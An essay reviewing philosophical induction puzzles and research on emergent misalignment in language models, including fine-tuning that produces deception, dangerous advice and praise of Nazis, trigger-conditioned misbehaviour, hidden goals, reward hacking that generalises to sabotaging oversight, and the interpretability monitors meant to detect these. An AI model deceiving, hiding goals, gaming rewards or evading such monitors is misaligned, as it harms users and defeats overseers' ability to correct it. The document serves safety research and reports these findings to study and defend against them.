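*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that Goodman rejects the obvious answer, that "green" is simpler, because simplicity depends on the language. Suppose "bleen" means blue before 2030 and green afterwards. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "all emeralds are grue" is the short hypothesis, and "all emeralds are green" becomes "all emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards".

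Goodman thought that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched in their habits of classifying things. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that those habits might be a historical accident, and that a neural network does not share that history. "Line" and "yellow" fitted the maze agents' training equally well, and the agents did not learn the one their designers intended.

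Briggs (2015), in *The Problem Of Grue Isn't*, rejects Goodman's riddle as a confusion about causes. We expect emeralds to stay green because what makes them green does not depend on the date. But "green before a certain date and red afterwards" is a good hypothesis about a leaf in autumn, because something in the leaf will cause the change. A follower of Goodman could answer that people also learn about causes from past cases, so the same problem applies to claims about causes. The leaf example is still useful here, because interpretability researchers look inside models to find causes.

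### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke published the other puzzle in 1982, as a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

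On that reading the answer should have been 5, and every sum the person has done fits both functions. Recalling a rule learned at school doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way. Pointing to how the person would answer larger sums doesn't help either, because some numbers are too large for anyone to add, and the sceptic can move the exception to those numbers.

David Lewis defended the everyday answer by arguing that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while "quadding" means doing something different, which makes it "worse by a disjunction". His reply requires some things to be objectively more alike than others, and critics doubt that this idea extends to mathematical functions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022).

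Kripke's puzzle is less of a problem for auditors than Goodman's. Kripke's sceptic lets us know everything about a person's mind and past behaviour, and asks what makes 125 the *correct* answer to 68 + 57. An auditor only needs to predict which answer the model will give. The encyclopedia gives the example of Smith, who never carries and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We can predict that she will answer 52 to 37 + 25, whether she is adding badly or computing some other function correctly. An auditor can likewise predict a model's lies without deciding whether it is failing at honesty or succeeding at something else.

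Real networks sometimes depart from a rule outside the range of their training. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, report that models trained on sums up to a certain length were almost perfect at those lengths, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They also gave models an explicit rule for adding digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, and 39 right at 35 digits. All the written steps were correct in only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit answers. A correct answer was therefore poor evidence that the model had followed the rule, though the other 66 don't prove that it used another method, because the written steps need not match what the network computed internally.

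Models with similar scores can also differ in what they have learned. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of a set of word problems directly, and Qwen3-8B solved 90.2%. When they instead had to derive a general formula from a similar problem and apply it, Qwen3-32B scored 86.9% and Qwen3-8B scored 72.0%.

### Arvan's argument

Arvan applies these puzzles to the functions that language models learn, where a function is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. His argument has four steps:

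1. Language models are so complex that researchers have to interpret what they have learned largely by observing their outputs and internal activity.
2. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned ones fit equally well. These differ from it only later, or under conditions nobody has tested.
3. Nobody can therefore reliably infer that a model, or any part of one, has learned a particular function before those conditions arise.
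4. The probability of misalignment is, in the paper's words, "always vastly greater than the probability of 'alignment'", however much evidence researchers collect.

In January 2025 Arvan presented the argument in an essay for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compared "tell humans the truth" with a function that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies. All the data up to that moment fit both functions. That date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. He also applied it to interpretability, arguing that the millions of concepts Anthropic had reported finding inside a model did not show what the model had learned.

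His other example is harder to answer. No language model has ever had power over humanity, for instance by controlling critical infrastructure, so no test has shown what one would do with such power. Researchers can only simulate the situation and hope that the results carry over to the real one.

### Complete access to the weights

Nobody can examine Goodman's emeralds of 2030 yet, but anyone who has a model's weights can already calculate its output for any input. As long as the weights stay fixed, the model's response to each input is settled before future conditions reveal it. If developers continue to train the model, they get a new function and have to examine it again.

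Arvan describes the number of possible prompts as uncountable. For a model that accepts inputs of limited length it is finite, though hopelessly large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, the number of inputs exactly 1,000 fragments long is

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

Nobody can test a model on every input, and there may be no general shortcut. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete. This means that one bad input is enough to prove a system unsafe, but no known method can quickly prove every safe system safe. The result concerns the hardest cases, but a particular network may be easier to verify. An engineer can prove that a circuit that adds column by column works for numbers of any length without trying every sum, because the same argument covers every column. To do the same for a language model, interpretability researchers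 would have to find this kind of structure in it.

Arvan's answer is the first step of his argument: a model's weights aren't labelled with words like "honest", so researchers who want to describe the model in such words have to go back to observing it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives him some support, arguing that current methods of matching internal directions and circuits to everyday psychological categories are too fragile, and that researchers should ground them in studies of behaviour across many contexts. *the limited upside of interpretability* adds that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in its actual environment, although it accepts that coarser models could make some reliable predictions about new situations.

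These are good reasons to expect reading the weights to be slow and incomplete, but they do not show that it is impossible. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* compares networks to physical systems, where people can study large-scale phenomena such as waves separately from what happens at smaller scales. If networks separate into levels in the same way, researchers might understand the level that matters for safety without understanding everything below it. The post concedes that this separation may be hard to prove, but replies that if a technique based on unproven assumptions turns out to work, it "is still a win". This is a fair answer to a claim of impossibility, but it is less useful to a developer who must decide whether to release a model and needs some reason to believe the assumptions beforehand.

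### What a change of behaviour requires

Given the same input, a model with fixed weights computes the same probabilities in June as in December. It can therefore follow the rule "tell the truth until 1 January 2026" only if something in its input indicates the date, such as a timestamp or a news report, and some part of the network responds to that information. Researchers could have tested Arvan's example in 2025 by telling the model that the date had passed and that it was now in charge. Such a test would have exposed the models that wrote insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024.

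Arvan could reply that a model might change its behaviour only after a signal that testers can't fake, such as gaining real control of a power grid or receiving a message with a digital signature that only one person can produce. Behavioural tests would then miss the change. But the network would still need machinery to recognise the signal and act on it, and that machinery would be in the weights before the signal arrived.

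If a model were disposed to deceive only after a certain date or once it had gained power, auditors could in principle find that disposition beforehand. They would have to find a connection between the model's representations of dates or power and deception. Finding the representations alone would not be enough, since any useful model needs them. The connection might not be a separate component, because the model could work out when to deceive with the same general reasoning it uses for everything else.

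The most worrying misaligned model would not need a special trigger. Arvan argues that the best strategy for achieving a misaligned goal is to hide it, so a model with such a goal would behave well for as long as people could stop it. As with Briggs's leaf, the good phase and the bad one would have the same cause. Lewis's objection to quaddition does not count against this possibility, because the rule "pursue the goal by whatever means will work" contains no arbitrary exception.

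A lasting hidden goal would give auditors something to find even while the model behaves well. The saboteur model was already reasoning about its goal when it refused to release another model without authorisation. If a model would instead misbehave only on an arbitrary signal, that switch might leave no trace in the activations until the signal first came, and auditors would have to find it in the weights.

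### Bridges, drugs and people

If Arvan's second step were enough to make prediction hopeless, it would apply far beyond AI. Every observation of a bridge that fits "this bridge can carry lorries" also fits "this bridge can carry lorries until noon on Tuesday". Drug trials have the same gap. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular reaction, the trial gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases would be

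$$(1 - 0.001)^{3{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

The calculation depends on future patients resembling those in the trial. The data cannot rule out that the drug will become poisonous in 2030, but people still consider drug trials useful.

Arvan accepts the comparison with people, and writes that society can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only as it does from human beings, through "police, military and social practices" that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But this proposal also depends on prediction, and every observation that fits "deterrence works on this model" also fits "deterrence works on this model until next year". If underdetermination is enough to rule out interpretability, it also rules out deterrence.

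He would probably answer that bridges and drugs do not have goals and cannot recognise a test. This difference is real and makes a clean test result weaker evidence about a language model than about a drug. But it is a fact about language models in particular, and a general argument that applied to any finite body of evidence would not have needed it. Researchers can also investigate it, for example by suppressing a model's representations of being tested and seeing whether the model behaves worse.

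### Many functions, little probability

In the final step of his argument, Arvan infers the probability of misaligned functions from their number. This inference requires a further assumption, such as that every function is equally likely.

A model that has only four possible inputs, and behaves either well or badly on each, has 16 possible patterns of behaviour. If tests show that it behaves well on three of the inputs, two patterns remain, which differ only on the fourth. If all 16 were equally likely before testing, the chance of bad behaviour on the fourth input is still 50%. The same is true with any number of inputs. If 100 remain untested, only one in $2^{100}$ of the remaining patterns is good on all of them, so under the same assumption misalignment would be vastly more probable than alignment.

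Training does not pick a function at random from those that fit the training data. If it did, a model that had passed a million tests would have only an even chance of passing the next, and a language model would write nonsense in reply to almost any new question, since most functions that fit its training data do. Neither is true of trained models.

Functions that match every test until some later date escape this objection, because no test so far could count against them. Their probability depends on how plausible they were to begin with. For an aligned function $A$, a misaligned one $M$ and evidence $E$, Bayes' theorem gives

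$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid M)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(M)}$$

If both functions fit the evidence equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the evidence does not change their relative probability. Misaligned functions can be improbable as a group even if there are infinitely many of them. For example, if a function that turns bad after one year has a probability of 5%, one that turns bad after two years has 2.5%, and so on, halving each time, their total probability is 10%.

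Arvan could fairly ask what justifies the 5%. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that logic alone cannot justify it, because deduction does not establish any connection between data a learner has seen and data it has not. Every prediction therefore depends on an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers usually defend a bias by pointing to its past successes, which is itself an induction. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, treats this as a problem for all of science, where scientists accept some models as legitimate options and dismiss others that the data support equally well, and the reason for doing so needs explaining.

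Arvan is therefore right that evidence by itself never settles what a model will do. However, his claim that misalignment is far more probable also needs a starting assumption, and the one that would support it most directly leads to false predictions about trained networks. He could instead hold that no such probability is ever justified. That view is consistent, but it would leave him no grounds for expecting models to misbehave or for trusting the police to stop them.

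### The assumption that remains

Internal evidence can help where behaviour cannot, because two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour may predict different activations. Suppose that 10% of models trained in a certain way hide a harmful goal. Suppose also that a particular internal signal appears in 80% of the models that hide one and 5% of those that don't. If an auditor finds the signal in a new model, the probability that it hides a harmful goal rises to

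$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

All three starting figures would have to come from other models that researchers had trained and examined. They apply to the new model only if its training tends to produce the same kinds of function, with the same internal signs. A reading of a model's activations therefore supports a prediction only if we also assume something about what training tends to produce. That assumption can be modest when the new situation is close to the tested ones, but it must be much stronger to predict how a model would use real power over people.

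*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how training data shape a network's structure and how that structure affects generalisation. It answers the objection that such understanding is out of reach by citing the interpretable structure that sparse autoencoders have found in large models. That evidence is weaker than it looked, because similar tools have also produced readable features from untrained networks. The paper also concedes that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

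Addition is a small example of how knowing about a model's training can help predict its failures. The models that Barman and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on short sums, and those scores did not indicate where they would fail. Someone who knew the length of the longest sums in their training data could have made a good guess.

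## Forecasting misalignment from training data

Misaligned behaviour is harder to forecast than mistakes in long sums, because it may not be obviously related to the data that produced it. Researchers found the best-known example by accident, and much of the work since then is about whether anyone could have predicted it.

### Insecure code and its side effects

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Broad misbehaviour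 that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples is now called emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. The training data for one paired the same requests with secure code. The data for the other contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant must have bad intentions to insert security holes unasked, but not to supply them for a class.

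The effect appears across several models and kinds of training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested versions of GPT-4.1 on 320 provocative prompts. A grader rated the worst of ten answers to each prompt on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. The models averaged 0.07 before fine-tuning, 0.39 after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 0.71 after fine-tuning on just 800 wrong answers to trivia questions.

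Nobody had forecast emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident. Anyone reading the training data would have seen bad code, but would have had little reason to expect the trained model to praise Nazis. Once the model existed, ordinary questions were enough to reveal the problem. Now that the result is known, someone reading a dataset can roughly forecast that harmful answers users did not ask for, if they fill the dataset, are likely to cause misaligned behaviour beyond the topics it covers. A method that examines a model's internals is useful for forecasting only if it improves on that forecast.

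### The toxic persona

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) investigates what connects the training to the behaviour. The researchers found the same effect with bad advice on health, law and other subjects. For example, after GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, it was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank. People would describe the training as "bad car advice" and the result as "being evil", so the researchers suspected that the model had its own category that covered both.

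The researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They kept 1,000 candidates from among the features whose activity had risen most. They steered the original model with each candidate to see whether it began to misbehave, and steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction to see whether they recovered. Ten features stood out, and the researchers then read the texts that most activated those features.

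The most effective feature activated most strongly on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it suppressed the fine-tuned models' misbehaviour. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues proposed that a model learns many characters from the text it is first trained on. In their account, playing a villain makes a model more likely to give bad advice, so training it on bad advice strengthens the villain character, including that character's other behaviours.

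They also tested whether the toxic persona feature could give an early warning. They mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions and found no misalignment on their test questions until 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad.

The method detected a tendency in an existing model, so it was less of a forecast than it sounds. The researchers had picked the feature by studying models they knew to be misaligned, and they could measure its rise only after training a model on the mixture. If the models with 5% bad data really were harmless, the rise would have been a false alarm.

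Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings. This suggests that the feature may have registered a tendency that the standard questions missed, though the comparison is loose because their mixture contained ordinary chat instead of secure code. An ordinary question with the right formatting would also have revealed the tendency.

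Wang and colleagues also checked whether they could have found the toxic persona feature without test questions designed for known misbehaviour. When they ranked features only by how their activity changed on the fine-tuning examples, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic features were among the top 100. But to find which of those 100 mattered, they still had to steer the model and test for misbehaviour they already knew about.

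### Scoring a dataset before training

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that can be applied before any fine-tuning. It uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. For "evil", the model answers questions under some instructions to be evil and others to be kind. Subtracting the average activation for one set from the average for the other gives the vector $v$, as with the probe for the 2024 trigger.

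To screen a dataset, researchers run its examples through the model and measure how far the activations lie along this direction. In its simplest form, the score for $n$ examples with activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_i \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If one dataset scores much higher than another, the forecast is that it will push the model further towards the trait.

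According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. Both quantities come from the trained model, so the correlation is not a forecast, but it supports forecasting by showing that movement along the vector matters. Chen and colleagues then proposed scoring the data to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. This method can flag misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet, but someone must first choose the trait to look for, so it will miss a dataset that teaches something nobody has a vector for.

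#### Against a model that reads the data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared a related method with reading the training data. The data was for preference training, in which a model sees pairs of responses to the same prompt and learns to favour the one labelled better. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, refused harmful requests before this training. Afterwards it often complied when a request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

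Goodfire's researchers averaged the difference between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals to get a direction. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched it. When they removed the top 30,000 pairs and repeated the training, harmful responses fell by 63%. This was a larger reduction than they got by having a language model rate every pair for toxicity, and it cost about $30 in computing time rather than $500. However, the language model's ratings worked better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs they tried. Those ratings also measured toxicity in general, whereas the researchers built the direction from the specific behaviour they wanted to trace, so the method found the cause of a side effect that was already known.

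### Where the damage will appear

Li and colleagues took datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and forecast which questions would bring it out. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's activations on 822 prompts from real users and measured how far each prompt $x$ lay from the average training prompt:

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x),\, \bar{h}_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Another model rated the fine-tuned models' answers for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be rated more evil when the prompt was closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly opposite and 0 means they are unrelated. For the same models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07, so the pattern is not simply due to some prompts drawing bad answers from any model.

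The forecast used only information available before training. The ratings were averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so a forecast for a single prompt would probably be less accurate. For three of the four datasets, the prompts closest to the training data also tended to be the most open-ended, so a person could have ranked them by open-endedness without looking inside the model. That would not have worked for insecure code, where open-endedness and closeness to the training data were not strongly related.

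Li and colleagues reject the idea that the models switch to an evil character. They rewrote the same content as advice or code, and the code versions caused less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several fine-tuned models. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its behaviour worse.

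This is compatible with the OpenAI result, since the toxic persona feature distinguished misaligned versions of GPT-4o from aligned ones whether they had trained on code or advice. But it means researchers cannot assume that a direction derived from one kind of bad data will work on another. Misalignment may also depend on more than the data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that claims about which data do most harm often overlook simple settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

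#### Checking during training

Developers who cannot forecast misalignment from the training data can still monitor how the model changes during fine-tuning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, from models before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the activations had moved along each direction. They fitted a monitor to the results from four datasets and tested it on three others.

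Across 468 saved versions of the models, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before or at the same time as the standard questions showed misalignment. In runs where the two coincided, testing the model at every step would have caught the problem just as early but taken more computation. The researchers therefore recommend using the monitor, which needs little computation, to decide when to run the full tests. They warn that it may need recalibrating for other models and kinds of training.

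Reading a training dataset can give a misleading impression of its effects. One of the test datasets, made to cause emergent misalignment, consists of numbers with sinister associations. It did not cause emergent misalignment in these models, at least on the standard questions, so the monitor had to learn not to flag such runs. But Betley and colleagues had already found that models trained on these numbers could misbehave when a question resembled the training data. A run that counts as safe on the standard questions may therefore still produce a model that misbehaves on others.

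### What preference data will teach

The most ambitious forecasts so far concern the side effects of ordinary training. Ai2 publishes the data, intermediate versions and training recipes for its Olmo models, so outsiders can repeat the training and change one part at a time. Goodfire used these materials to predict what preference training would do. The full study, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), came out in June 2026, and Ai2 described the work in September.

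The researchers took Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 had assembled for Olmo, and ran it through a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not yet had preference training. An SAE showed which features were active in each response. They grouped features that tend to occur together, such as those for refusing a request, and grouped pairs whose responses had similar content. For pair $i$ and feature group $m$, the score $u_{i,m}$ is positive if the features appear more in the preferred response and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. The forecast for a set of pairs $B_k$ is

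$$\Delta_{k,m} = \underset{i \in B_k}{\text{mean}}\; u_{i,m} \;-\; \underset{i \notin B_k}{\text{mean}}\; u_{i,m}$$

Suppose that of 100 pairs about fictional crimes, 60 have a refusal only in the rejected response and 10 have one only in the preferred response. If the 60 pairs score −1, the 10 score 1 and the other 30 score 0, the mean is −0.5. If the mean in the rest of the data is 0.1, then $\Delta$ is −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6, and the forecast is that training will make the model less likely to refuse such requests.

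The researchers then trained the model and compared its responses before and after. Their forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed. A second version of the method, which made forecasts for particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. Some of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

For the 90% figure, the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, using the same features as in the forecast, and preference training is designed to move a model towards the preferred responses. The result shows that the features capture what a model learns from the data about familiar prompts. Emergent misalignment was surprising because what models learned also affected their responses to prompts nothing like the training data, and the 90% figure does not test for that.

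#### Known and unknown side effects

The forecasts of specific behaviours are more informative. One was that training on Dolci would weaken the model's refusals, and independent benchmarks of harmful requests confirmed it. However, Goodfire's earlier project had already found a similar problem in OLMo 2. Developers also routinely run such benchmarks, which would have revealed the weakened refusals without the forecast, but only after training.

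The narrower changes would have been harder to catch. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that general tests of sycophancy showed almost no change, even though the trained model had begun to praise users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. The model also gave more web links in reply to questions on sensitive subjects, and nearly all of the links were invented. The prompts in the oddest group of training pairs were requests for stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The preferred responses contained the story, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. After training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

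The fish stories are the clearest example of a forecast made before anyone knew of the behaviour, and nobody would have written a test for them. Someone reading the data might have noticed them, because the pairs make their lesson obvious, but they are a tiny part of a very large dataset. Goodfire argues that a language model reading the data has to guess what another model will learn from it, whereas features measure this directly. That difference matters most when the lesson is hidden, but this one was easy to see, so a language model that read and sorted all the pairs might well have found it too.

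#### From forecast to remedy

Researchers cannot always remove a behaviour, even after tracing it to training examples. Bhalla and colleagues had the most success with refusals. When they subtracted a penalty for the unwanted feature from the training reward, models of several sizes refused more harmful requests and kept much of their improvement in other abilities. They also tried to reduce four of the narrower behaviours, but only invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount, and some remained.

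Filtering out the questionable fan fiction did not fully stop the model from learning to write it. The researchers found many more examples in the data for an earlier stage of Olmo's training, and they suspect that related examples in Dolci strengthened what the model had already learned. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar difficulty with another stage of Olmo's training. Many broad behaviours, with refusal the main exception, came back even when the model trained only on a narrow slice of the data, such as coding examples. The post's best guess is that the data push the model into an assistant-like mode that brings these behaviours with it. If so, they can't be traced to a small set of examples.

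### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Developers can respond to a bad forecast by diluting the harmful data, training on good data afterwards or giving the model a reason for the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues showed in April 2026 that each of these remedies can leave the model with conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt contains a reminder of the harmful data.

For one experiment they wrote recipes that contained poison if, and only if, the dish was fish. A version of GPT-4o trained with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the user said "I feel bored on a fishing trip" instead of "on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Other experiments used insecure code:

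| Model and training | Standard questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The cue in the first two rows was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. In the third, it was a note that the user was preparing a class. The third result also corrects the original study, which used this condition as a control. A stated good purpose had confined emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 to prompts that mention such a purpose, rather than preventing it. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

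The remedies still helped, and ten thousand good examples left very little misbehaviour even with the cue. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial. But a developer who ran only the standard tests would have judged all of these models equally safe.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected, and leaves it out afterwards. In one test, the training examples gave the model facts about Hitler's life as if they were its own. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to a specially formatted question about its name. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this, but putting that sentence back in the prompt brought the rate close to 100%. Some models gave the name even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".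 Results varied widely between training runs, and the behaviour was much harder to trigger after inoculation with a different prompt.

Reading the training data helped predict most of these results. Dubiński and colleagues chose cues that resembled the harmful examples and confirmed their effect with ordinary questions, without looking at activations. But a developer with millions of mixed examples would not know which ones the cues should resemble, and someone reading the instruction against unexpected characters would hardly expect it to have the opposite effect.

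Li and colleagues found the worst behaviour on prompts close to the training data, so an internal measure of that closeness might narrow the search for misaligned behaviour. But their simple distance measure did not predict how models behaved when they paraphrased a prompt or added random text to it. A more elaborate measure did, but they had to fit it to the answers of models that were already misaligned.

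Asking the model about itself is an easier test. Vaugrante and colleagues had models rate their own harmfulness, and across 15 models the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness. The ratings were less reliable after models were retrained in a way meant to fix them. Models trained on wrong trivia and then on correct answers rated themselves at 0.14 on average, close to harmless, while their measured harmfulness was still 0.43.

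### Traits in data that look unrelated

Sometimes a model picks up a trait that a reader could not find in its training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently meaningless text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which a "teacher" model is told that it is obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trained only on those numbers may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when later asked for its favourite animal.

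A filter for mentions of cats would have removed nothing, because the data were only numbers. Someone who knew which model wrote the numbers, and under what instructions, could have guessed that they might carry the trait, so a record of those facts may be more useful than the data themselves. After training, a single question about animals reveals the student model's preference, but someone has to think to ask it.

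An internal method can make the forecast before training, but it has the same limitation. *Where do LLM values come from* describes 2026 work by a different Wang and colleagues, who turned a dataset into a direction and used it to steer a student model not yet trained on that data while asking for its favourite animal. The model's answer indicated what training on the data would do. The researchers would not have known what to ask about a trait nobody suspected.

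It is unclear how widely the effect applies. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and other researchers have found it in small open models. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect is less of a risk for developers who train all of a model's weights.

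### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

All of these experiments used datasets that existed before training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task and a grader rewards the successful ones, so there is no finished dataset to read beforehand. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models became more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on tasks in the company's production training environments. Inoculation prompts greatly reduced the effect. Dubiński and colleagues note that later training on human feedback left misbehaviour that depended on the context.

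In a separate experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose when a model began to cheat during training, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Cheating can therefore give developers a useful warning, which they can detect by reading transcripts or using existing activation monitors for reward hacking. They can also look for loopholes in the grader before training starts.

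The same study tried to prevent the damage by first training a model on documents that described cheating as compatible with good values. The model adopted this belief and defended it in debate, but that did not protect it from emergent misalignment. Its statements about cheating were a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it.

In June 2025, five months before Anthropic's report, Wang and colleagues warned that models rewarded for undetected cheating might generalise to broader misbehaviour. They had trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but the toxic persona feature had become more active, which was a reason to distrust that score. Other tests that did not rely on interpretability showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

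## What a theory of generalisation would have to supply

Researchers could forecast the side effects of training on insecure code only after they had seen them once. To forecast the effects of training that nobody has tried, they would need a theory of generalisation, an account of how training determines what a model does on inputs unlike its training data. Apollo Research has made tests of existing models its second priority because, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026*, they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now mainly studies whether and how scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, will arise in future systems.

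### Four requirements

A forecaster would start with the training data, the training method and whatever internal evidence is available. From these, the theory should make it possible to work out:

1. which solution training will reach when several fit the training data equally well
2. how that solution will act on new kinds of input
3. how likely the prediction is to be right
4. under what conditions the prediction stops being reliable.

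For the agent that learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, a good theory would have predicted that the training produces agents that follow colour instead of shape. It would also have predicted what such an agent does when the line is red and a gem is yellow. Because chance affects what each agent learns, the right forecast for a single agent would have been a high probability rather than a certainty. A forecaster should also be able to check whether the theory still applies in a given case, such as an agent that sees the maze in black and white.

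### Guarantees for more of the same

Statisticians can already guarantee how well a model will do on new examples, as long as these come from the same source as the examples used to test it. If a model has a certain error rate on $n$ fresh examples, then with probability $1 - \delta$

$$\text{true error} \le \text{test error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose the maze agent reaches the line in all of 10,000 fresh mazes. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the square root is about 0.012, so the agent should fail in at most 1.2% of further mazes of the same kind. This bound is valid, but it does not apply to mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, where the agent usually went to the gem.

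Some guarantees do cover a change of source, by adding a term for how different the two sources are:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{old}} + d(P_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{new}})$$

Here $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same event. The training mazes never contained a gem, so $d$ is 1, and the guarantee holds even if the agent fails every time. But $d$ counts all differences between mazes, including those that don't affect the agent's choices. A tighter guarantee would have to count only the differences that do, and finding those requires studying the agent's mechanism.

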